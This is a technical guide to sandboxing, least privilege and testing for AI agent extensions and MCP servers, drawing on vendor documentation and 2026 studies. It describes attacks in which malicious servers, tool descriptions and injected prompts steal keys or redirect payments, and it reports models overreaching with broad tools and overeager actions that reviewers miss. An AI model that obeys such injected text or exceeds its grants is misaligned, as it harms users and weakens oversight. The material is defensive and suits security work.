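An agent program's settings determine which hooks run, which MCP servers start and which commands need approval. An extension that can edit these settings can loosen its own limits. NVIDIA notes that hooks and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an extension that can write to one settings file may be able to run code with the user's full rights. If someone commits the altered settings to a shared repository, everyone who clones it gets them too.

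Permission to write in the workspace often includes these files, because agent programs keep project settings there. OpenAI therefore makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders, and everything inside them, read-only in Codex's standard workspace mode. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too.

OpenAI documents the protection for `.codex` and `.agents` only where they already exist as folders, so developers should test what happens when they are missing, and it may be worth creating empty ones. The documentation also describes the protected folders as directly under each writable folder, but the configuration that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex makes all of `~/development` writable. Anyone who copies that line should check whether the protection reaches the individual projects inside, or list each project separately.

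The documented list of protected paths doesn't include instruction files such as AGENTS.md, although the agent reads them at the start of later sessions. Anthropic expects attacks on such lasting memory to become more important as agents keep more context between sessions. A developer can make these files read-only too, but must then edit them by hand when a project's conventions change.

NVIDIA's rule is stricter than asking the user for approval. The agent must not modify any agent configuration file, and the user must not be able to approve such a change through the agent program. Only a person editing the file directly may change it. This blocks configuration changes made through the agent, but it also prevents the changelog extension from registering its companion skill.

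A less strict design lets the extension request an installation without touching the settings:

1. The extension writes the skill's name, version and hash to an ordinary file.
2. An installer outside the sandbox, which belongs to the agent program, downloads the package and checks the hash.
3. The installer compares the skill's declaration with the administrator's ceiling and refuses it if it asks for too much.
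4. It shows the declaration to the user and names the extension that made the request.
5. If the user agrees, the installer writes the settings, and the skill becomes available in the next session.

The new skill starts with its own grants and inherits none from the changelog extension. The request format has no field for hooks or for changes to existing permissions, so the worst outcome is that the user approves an installation by mistake.

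This design would break NVIDIA's rule, because a click still leads to a settings change that the agent initiated. The strict rule suits a company whose administrators install all extensions centrally. A developer who tries several extensions a week might paste whatever lines each one supplies into the settings file. That is no more careful than clicking, and it skips the check of the declaration.

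### Local services and their brokers

Permission to connect to one local service can give an extension all of that service's rights, even though it can look as narrow as permission to read one file. The usual examples are Docker's background service in software development and a signed-in browser elsewhere.

| Service | What the permission appears to allow | What it can allow | A narrower arrangement | When that fails |
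|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's background service | Starting a container | Access to most of the user's files and, on many Linux machines, the whole disk | A broker that starts one approved image, or a second Docker service inside a virtual machine | The extension has to run arbitrary images with files from the host |
| A browser where the user is signed in | Opening web pages | Acting in every account with an open session | A new browser profile with one test account | The job concerns the user's real account |
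| Control of the desktop | Clicking and typing in one application | Using any program on the screen, perhaps including the agent program's approval window | A separate virtual desktop, with approvals on another device | The job needs an application on the real desktop |

Codex's list of permitted Unix sockets controls which services a command can contact. Permitting a socket gives the command access to everything the service offers, a weakness shared by lists of permitted domains. OpenAI advises using the setting that permits all sockets, whose name begins with `dangerously`, only in tightly controlled environments.

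A broker can offer one action in place of the whole service. For the changelog preview, the extension would hold a private connection to a broker that understands only "start the preview" and "stop the preview":

1. The extension sends "start the preview", with no other text.
2. The broker identifies the extension by its connection and finds the matching project in the user's grants.
3. It copies CHANGELOG.md to a new folder and starts a container from an image that the user has approved, identified by hash. The container can read that folder and no other part of the disk.
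4. It returns the preview's local address or a fixed error code.
5. After ten minutes, it stops the container and deletes the folder.

The extension can't choose the image, the folder or the options, which are the dangerous parts of a Docker request. If someone later adds an "extra options" field for convenience, the broker becomes a confused deputy with access to the disk.

The main drawback is the number of brokers. An extension with 20 privileged actions needs 20 sets of checks, each in code that runs outside the sandbox. A bug in any of them could expose more than the action it handles. In Anthropic's products, a home-made proxy was the component that failed. It therefore makes sense to write brokers only for a few frequent actions and leave rare ones to the user.

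For some of its own work, OpenAI uses an easier method, letting Codex run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval. These include listing pull requests and viewing the state and logs of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs containers. Each rule specifies the opening words of a command and takes one line to write instead of a program. However, the rule doesn't restrict the rest of the command, and the tool runs with the developer's own credentials. Even commands that only read can return private data, or text from a stranger that misleads the model.

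Approval prompts are less reliable when they depend on an extension's own labels. Codex always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool whose description marks it as destructive. This helps with an honest server, but a hostile one can leave out the label. A broker doesn't need the extension's labels because it has its own fixed list of actions, and its author can decide which ones need a prompt.

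### Splitting off the privileged part

When a change needs rights that the rest of the extension should never have, the author can split the extension into a small program that makes the privileged changes and an ordinary part that does everything else.

On Windows, Codex needs administrator rights to create user accounts and firewall rules, but not to edit code. Wiesen explains that OpenAI put the set-up work in a separate program so that Codex itself could run without administrator rights, and Windows would ask for administrator approval only when the set-up needed it.

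The changelog extension's git hook is a smaller case. It needs no administrator rights, but it does need to write inside the protected `.git` folder. Its author could proceed like this:

1. Move the writing of the hook into a separate program with two commands, `install-hook` and `remove-hook`.
2. Include the hook's text in that program, so that the ordinary part can't supply its own.
3. Install the program in a folder that the ordinary part can't change.
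4. Have the user start it directly, outside the agent, and choose the project.
5. Let the ordinary part check whether the hook exists and, if not, tell the user which command to run.

The user has one more thing to install and update, but a bad library in the daily part of the extension can't change what the hook does. The hook should also contain all its own code, because a hook that calls a script in the workspace would run whatever the extension had put there.

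Separating the privileged program from the ordinary one fails if the privileged program accepts a script or an arbitrary path from the ordinary one, or reads its settings from the project. Package installation is hard to handle this way because the packages' installation scripts would run with the privileged program's rights.

Privileged changes can also affect programs unrelated to the extension. OpenAI considered Windows' integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Marking the workspace as low-integrity would have let Codex write there from a low-integrity process, but as Wiesen points out, it would have let every other low-integrity process on the machine do the same. OpenAI instead chose access rules tied to an identifier that only the sandbox uses. These rules also stay on the real file system, so a set-up program should record its changes and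 be able to reverse them.

### How Claude Cowork moved its boundary

Deployed products combine these remedies, and practical pressure can change the combination, as it did in Cowork. In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. The virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and the `.claude` folder on the host. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

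Anthropic contrasts Cowork's first version with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no such process, so no component could grant an exception.

When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop and local MCP servers onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine.

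Cowork has since moved again. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, though existing desktop installations can still run them locally.

| | First version | Local sessions now | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the virtual machine | On the user's device | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
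| Shell commands and code | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the same temporary sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | In the virtual machine | On the user's device | Not in the cloud session |
| Limit on local files | The virtual machine sees only the shared folders | The virtual machine limits code; the app's permission checks limit file tools | The desktop app opens only connected folders and checks each call |

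Anthropic says that moving the agent loop has minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. That is fair for shell commands but less convincing for the product as a whole, since file tools, web fetches and plugins' MCP servers now run on the device, behind permission checks in the application. If those checks have a bug, the virtual machine no longer limits the damage. Extensions lost the most isolation, because local MCP servers used to run in an isolated system and now run on the user's own.

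Users gained reliability because, in local sessions, file and web tools keep working when the virtual machine is down. Only commands and code report that the workspace is unavailable.

Cloud sessions again run the agent loop and the code in one isolated place, but away from the laptop. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, it holds only tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for connected services never enter it. The desktop app brokers access to local files and the browser. Any file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers, so the user gives up local processing, and the agent loses access to the device when the app is offline.

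All three arrangements hide the agent's code from a company's endpoint security software, which watches programs on employees' machines for signs of attack. Administrators can export event logs, but Anthropic concedes that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A company that relies on this software may reasonably prefer a weaker sandbox that it can monitor.

### Agents that run without a person present

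Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has to change systems that customers are using. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent has tools, a place to run code and access to production resources, so a disposable copy can't replace the live systems.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) presents what Mehta and Agarwal's team at Microsoft concluded after a year in production. The team uses narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but found that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system manually. It therefore assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, and places controls in the surrounding software, where the agent can't inspect or influence them. The team reasons that an agent could bypass a control inside its own environment with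 a single tool call.

This design keeps those outside controls isolated. Microsoft allows many changes without prior human review but still requires it for irreversible actions with serious consequences. This depends on classifying actions correctly. Restarting a server, for instance, looks reversible, but it can permanently erase a customer's unsaved work.

OpenAI faces a similar problem with persistent agents, which keep running between tasks. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes an arrangement that combines trusted control-plane services, a sandbox for Codex's commands, automatic review, agent identity and monitoring. A control plane is the software that manages a system, rather than the software that does its work.

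In Codex, a second model, instead of a person, can review requests to cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Without automatic review, a persistent agent whose user is asleep would have to wait for approval or hold all its permissions in advance.

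Anthropic reports that a comparable reviewer in Claude Code blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and missed about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. If misses were independent, at least one of ten such actions would get through about 84% of the time. OpenAI's reviewer may do better or worse, but an agent that runs for months will send it many requests, so the sandbox itself has to block the ones that nobody should ever approve.

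OpenClaw, a persistent agent that connects to chat services, also separates trusted management from untrusted work. According to its documentation, a single virtual machine around an agent puts the agent's loop, chat connections, credentials and shell inside the same boundary, so nothing would separate the credentials from code that took over the shell. OpenClaw instead has a trusted gateway and lets untrusted work run on other machines, which its operator can replace.

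The project makes this argument while comparing itself with a competitor, but the reasoning is sound. It applies less to Cowork's first version, which kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. The gateway still acts on requests from the untrusted side, so it must be limited to a narrow list of actions, like any other broker. If it accepted requests to run arbitrary commands on its own machine, the separation would provide no protection.

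## Testing what the restrictions stop

An extension that stays within its grants behaves the same with or without a sandbox, so ordinary use doesn't reveal a missing restriction. The open-network bug in Claude Code's sandbox software and GitLab's unsandboxed build jobs could both go unnoticed for this reason. To find such faults, someone has to attempt a forbidden action and check that it fails.

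### Two tests for each grant

Each grant needs a test action that must succeed and another that must fail. The second should be just outside the grant, because many faults appear only near the boundary. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the reference MCP server for files, which checked only whether a path began with the text of the permitted path. Under that check, permission for `~/code/shop` would also give access to `~/code/shop-old`.

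For the changelog extension, the tests could be:

| Grant | Must succeed | Must fail | How to check the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `~/code/shop`, except `.env` files | Read the version file | Read a file in `~/code/shop-old`, and a `.env` file four folders deep | The file's text appears nowhere in the output |
| Write CHANGELOG.md | Add a line to it | Add a line to README.md | README.md is unchanged |
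| Reach api.github.com | List pull requests | Connect to a test server | The test server's log is empty |
| Read GITHUB_TOKEN | Read the variable | Read a second variable that holds a fake key | The fake key appears nowhere in the output |
| Request one commit | Commit CHANGELOG.md after approval | Commit CHANGELOG.md and README.md together | The project's history has no such commit |

The extension normally attempts nothing in the third column, so the developer needs a probe, a short program that tries each file, variable and network action and reports the result. The developer starts the probe with the command that normally starts the server, changing only the program's name, so that it runs under the same profile. This tests the profile, but not whether the agent program applies it to the server. To check that, the developer can build a test version of the server that makes the same attempts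 and have the agent program start it in the usual way.

The commit test should send the forbidden commit directly to the code that checks tool calls. If the tester asks the model to make the commit and the model declines, the test passes even if the check is broken. Some systems ask the user instead of refusing, as SkillGuard by Pan and colleagues does when a skill requests something undeclared. For these systems, the expected result is a request for the user's approval, which the test software must not grant.

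A test can also pass for the wrong reason, for example because a path in the probe is misspelled. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a study of security checks in MCP-style agent programs, pairs its test cases and runs copies of the code with checks removed. A developer can similarly delete one rule at a time from a sandbox profile on a disposable machine. If the test for a deleted rule still passes, it wasn't testing that rule.

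### Decoys and the run without a sandbox

Tests should never put real secrets at risk. They can use a decoy instead, which is a fake credentials file containing a long random string. If the string turns up elsewhere, a program has read the file. The tests try to send data to a server that the developer controls, which logs every connection. If the decoy's string arrives there, both the file rules and the network rules have failed.

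Huang, Tang and colleagues built a testing system, MCP-FSD, around decoys. It looks for tools whose arguments can make a server read files outside its intended scope, then runs three cases:

1. It sends a harmful call to the server without a sandbox. The response must contain the decoy's text, which proves that the attack works.
2. It sends a harmless call to the server inside the sandbox. The call must succeed, which proves that the sandbox hasn't simply broken the server.
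3. It sends the harmful call again, inside the sandbox. The decoy's text must be absent.

One case closely resembles the changelog extension's commit. The `git_add` tool in Anthropic's Git MCP server accepted a list of files without checking that they were inside the repository. A call could add a file from elsewhere on the disk, and a second tool that shows staged changes then returned the file's contents. Inside the sandbox, the same two calls produced a permission error. Anthropic fixed this in version 2026.1.14 by passing the list to the git program, which rejects paths outside the repository.

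MCP-FSD confirmed 150 vulnerable instances this way. An instance counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack and allowed the harmless call, so the success rate among the 150 is 100% by definition. The figure therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that operating-system isolation reliably enforces narrow limits without disrupting harmless use. The team ran the tests only on macOS. Language models drafted the boundaries, and nobody measured the boundaries' accuracy.

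The method is sound. In 144 of the 150 instances, a plain path was enough for the attack. The other six needed a valid document, such as a DOCX file, containing the path, because the tool would have rejected anything else before opening a file. For most instances, MCP-FSD checked the server's response for the decoy's exact text, but a hostile extension can encode the text first or send it somewhere else. The tester should therefore also check the test server's log and the sandbox's record of file access. To catch a forbidden write, the tester has to compare the files before and after the test, because a server can change a file without mentioning it in the response.

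### Repeating the tests and logging refusals

The developer should run the same tests on each platform and repeat them after every change to the profile and every update to the extension, the agent program or the operating system. The deeply nested `.env` file in the table may be unreadable on a Mac but readable on Linux, because Codex applies the same pattern differently there. Li and colleagues add that neither a user nor an auditing tool can judge whether a skill's sandbox is adequate unless the skill has to declare what it needs. Without that declaration, nobody knows which actions belong in the "must fail" column.

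Automatic audits can supplement these tests. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which runs a server in a container, sends hostile inputs to its tools and records its system calls, file access and connections. This method flagged all nine servers in a collection of deliberately vulnerable ones. The tool's source code analysis flagged only two, because it doesn't support JavaScript.

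Those results are weak evidence of accuracy, since the collection contained no safe servers. Five of the nine received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws were quite different, which suggests that the score mostly reflects something they had in common. One suggested use is to block a code change when the risk level is "critical", but none of the nine reached that level, so this rule would have allowed them all. A list of pass-or-fail tests taken from the declaration is a better basis for deciding what to block.

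Between tests, the developer has to rely on logs. A program outside the sandbox should write them so that an extension can't erase the record of its own actions. Each entry should give the time, the extension and its version, the action and its target, the rule that applied, and the decision. It shouldn't include file contents or tokens.

Refusals need their own log entries because a server can hide them. Huang, Tang and colleagues distinguish explicit denials, where the response shows the operating system's error, from silent ones, where the response is empty or harmless. An empty or harmless response doesn't show whether the sandbox blocked anything, or which action it blocked. An attempt to read a decoy should trigger an immediate alert, since no legitimate task requires it.

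### How AgentBox contains a server

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBox, the half of AgentBound that enforces declarations, against servers that attack the user. AgentBox puts each MCP server in its own Docker container and doesn't require changes to the server's code:

1. The agent program reads the server's declaration, and the user approves specific folders, variables and hosts.
2. AgentBox creates a container that includes only the approved folders, each either read-only or writable, and only the approved environment variables.
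3. A start-up script in the container installs the server's package from npm or PyPI.
4. The script looks up the addresses of the approved hosts, permits connections to them and blocks all other traffic.
5. The server starts.

The researchers implemented detailed control only for files, environment variables and the network. On Unix systems, a container can be given full access to a camera or microphone, but not partial access. Finer control over devices, location, the clipboard and notifications would need a separate trusted program on the user's machine.

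### What AgentBox stopped and what it missed

The first test used a server that the researchers wrote to steal an SSH key. With no restrictions, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key at all. Blocking only the network leaves a risk, because a server that has read a key can still pass it to the model in a tool's response.

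The other two sets were public. One had four servers with known malicious behaviour or flaws, and the other had ten vulnerable servers from a security challenge.

| What the attack did | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted a host that the server hadn't declared | 2 | Stopped |
| Used prompts or tool descriptions to reach protected resources | 4 | Stopped |
| Used the server's own code to reach files or a shell beyond its limits | 2 | Stopped |
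| Combined several methods | 1 | Stopped in part |
| Changed the recipient of a payment | 1 | Missed |
| Inserted hostile commands into a database query | 1 | Missed |
| Injected prompts that affected only the model | 2 | Missed |
| Exploited a flaw that didn't involve the machine's resources | 1 | Missed |

AgentBox stopped attacks that needed something outside the grants. The fake Google Maps server, for example, switched to an undeclared address, which the firewall blocked. AgentBox missed attacks that misused something the grants allowed. In the payment attack, a server that tells the time had a tool description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's address. A separate, legitimate server then made the transfer through its usual service. Neither server exceeded its permissions, and the only wrong argument was the recipient address. Preventing this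 requires checking where the address came from, as CaMeL does.

The database attack is similar. The server had to query its database to function, and AgentBox couldn't distinguish a hostile query from a normal one. The remedy is to fix the server's code, and a database account with fewer rights would limit the damage.

AgentBox can refuse a request only if it goes to a server in one of its containers, so in the four attacks in the second row, it wouldn't stop a misled model from using the agent program's own file tool or shell instead.

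Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBox prevents every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the permitted boundaries. A working sandbox does this almost by definition. It would be more useful to know how many real attacks exceed those boundaries, but that can't be determined from 14 hand-picked servers.

The declarations also favoured the defence. The researchers wrote them by hand for their own server and the ten challenge servers. For the other four, they used declarations generated from the original, harmless versions, and one tester approved the specific permissions. In practice, a malicious server's developer writes its declaration, and a hurried user approves it. The tests therefore show what AgentBox can do with a good declaration and a careful user. The results cover which attacks failed, but not how many of each server's ordinary functions still worked.

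### The cost of the container

Bühler and colleagues measured start-up times for five servers from these tests, averaging five runs on each system. The container added between 89 and 433 milliseconds:

| Server | Added on macOS | Added on Debian Linux |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key demonstration | 203 ms | 433 ms |
| Google Maps | 158 ms | 319 ms |
| Weather | 89 ms | 236 ms |
| Time | 160 ms | 181 ms |
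| WeChat | 321 ms | 276 ms |

Once a server was running, its AgentBox container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian. The operations were reading a variable, reading and writing a file, and fetching a web page. A call to a language model takes far longer than these delays, so speed is a poor reason to run a server without a container. The measurements exclude downloading and installing packages, so the user may wait considerably longer when AgentBox installs a server.

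### How models use permitted tools

A sandbox doesn't prevent the misuse of permitted tools, so it matters how often malicious instructions can make a model misuse them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured this with GrantBox, a test environment containing ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud systems, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious instructions, each with a plausible reason attached. They paired each request with five randomly chosen malicious instructions, giving 500 cases for each model in each of two modes. The model either chose each tool after seeing the previous result (step-by-step mode) or wrote a complete plan first (planning mode).

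| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Planning helped three of the four models, but the plan only guided them, whereas CaMeL's interpreter enforces its plan. Zhang and colleagues tested no defences and designed the attacks to be convincing, so these figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in normal use. Newer models may also resist better. Even so, the results are a good reason not to count a model's judgement as one of the restrictions on an extension.

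Models also use more power than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, in which a simulated agent has three narrow tools and three broad ones, all able to do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool too early in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios. Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 others after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

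*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing a skill and on choosing tools within an assigned skill. In the second task, between 44% and 61% of the answers included tools outside the minimum needed. The benchmark is deliberately tempting, because the broader tools often require less input and models aren't told to prefer narrow ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 56% of these cases but in fewer than 10% of the ToolPrivBench scenarios. This gap is so large that developers can't use either figure to predict how a model will behave with their own tools.

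Labeling tools with their privilege level makes models somewhat less likely to choose over-privileged ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models with each tool's privilege level and cost in its description. The share of over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. In nearly half the scenarios, the agent still used a risky tool or failed to complete the task, so labels can supplement enforcement but can't replace it.

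### What extensions declare and what they use

To find out whether an extension's grants are too broad, the developer has to compare them with what the extension does, because a test of the sandbox doesn't show this. Pandey and colleagues studied marketplace skills and found that 39% of the 770 that declared any tools listed more than their contents could use, while only 22% had declarations that matched their contents. Some skills overstated one kind of access and understated another. Declarations tended to omit shell commands and network access and to overstate file reading.

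Those comparisons are based mainly on reading each skill's contents, because one trial run reveals much less. Half of the skills could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve of all skills was seen using a shell during its run. Some skills contained a set-up script that changes the agent's configuration, but the script never ran because no other file mentioned it. The logs also included the agent's own activity. In the smaller group that had a comparison run without the skill, shell use appeared in every comparison run as well. A developer measuring an extension's use of permissions needs the same comparison to avoid attributing to the extension actions that the agent takes anyway.

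*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined excess permissions in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud company runs on demand. Applications that used wildcards in their policies did not need 99% of their permissions. The average overprivilege ratio was 95.94 when all functions shared one policy and 3.60 when each had its own. An MCP server that runs all its tools in one sandbox resembles an application with a shared policy, so splitting a large server may remove more excess permissions than editing its list of grants.

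### Trimming unused grants

Grants tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that servers request more access as they gain features but keep that access after dropping those features. Logs of permitted actions can show which grants to remove.

Suppose the changelog extension has its original five grants and a sixth for hooks.slack.com, which version 1.2.0 added. Over 50 runs, it uses four of the six:

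| Grant | Runs that used it | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Read the workspace | 50 | Limit it to the `.git` folder, the changelog and the version file, if the extension opened nothing else |
| Write CHANGELOG.md | 50 | None |
| Reach api.github.com | 50 | None |
| Read GITHUB_TOKEN | 50 | None |
| Reach hooks.slack.com | 0 | Suspend it and ask the user if the extension needs it |
| Request a git commit | 0 | Remove it, because this developer commits by hand |

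Fifty runs without a single use can look like proof that a grant is unnecessary, but rare needs often escape notice. If the extension needs a grant in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no use in 50 runs is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

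The true rate could therefore be as high as about 6%, or one run in 17. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which also gives 6%. Rarer needs are even easier to miss:

| How often the extension really needs the grant | Chance of no use in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 run in 20 | 8% |
| 1 run in 50 | 36% |
| 1 run in 100 | 61% |

The developer would need 299 runs without a use to bring the upper limit below 1%. Pandey and colleagues read 140 skills that their scanner had classified as harmless and found no missed threats. They used the same calculation, which put the upper limit on the scanner's miss rate at about 2.1%.

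The formula also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of future ones. Suppose the extension posts to Slack only for a major release, and all 50 runs fell between two major releases. The log would show no use of the Slack grant, however many runs it covered, but the extension would still need it for the next major release.

The decision should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on the count. Removing the Slack grant closes a route by which source code could leave the machine, and a mistaken removal delays one announcement. But an extension that restores backups may use its most important grant once a year, and without that grant it would fail when someone needed to restore data.

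Removing a permission by mistake also shouldn't push the agent towards something riskier. ToolPrivBench tested temporary faults rather than permission refusals, but a model may respond to both by trying a tool with broader permissions. The agent program should name the suspended grant, offer to restore it, and prevent the agent from using the shell to get around the suspension. Before removing any permission, the developer can also search the extension's code for the condition that triggers each unused access. If the code contacts Slack only when a version number ends in `.0.0`, one trial release in a test channel is a quicker way to check whether the access is needed than 299 ordinary runs.
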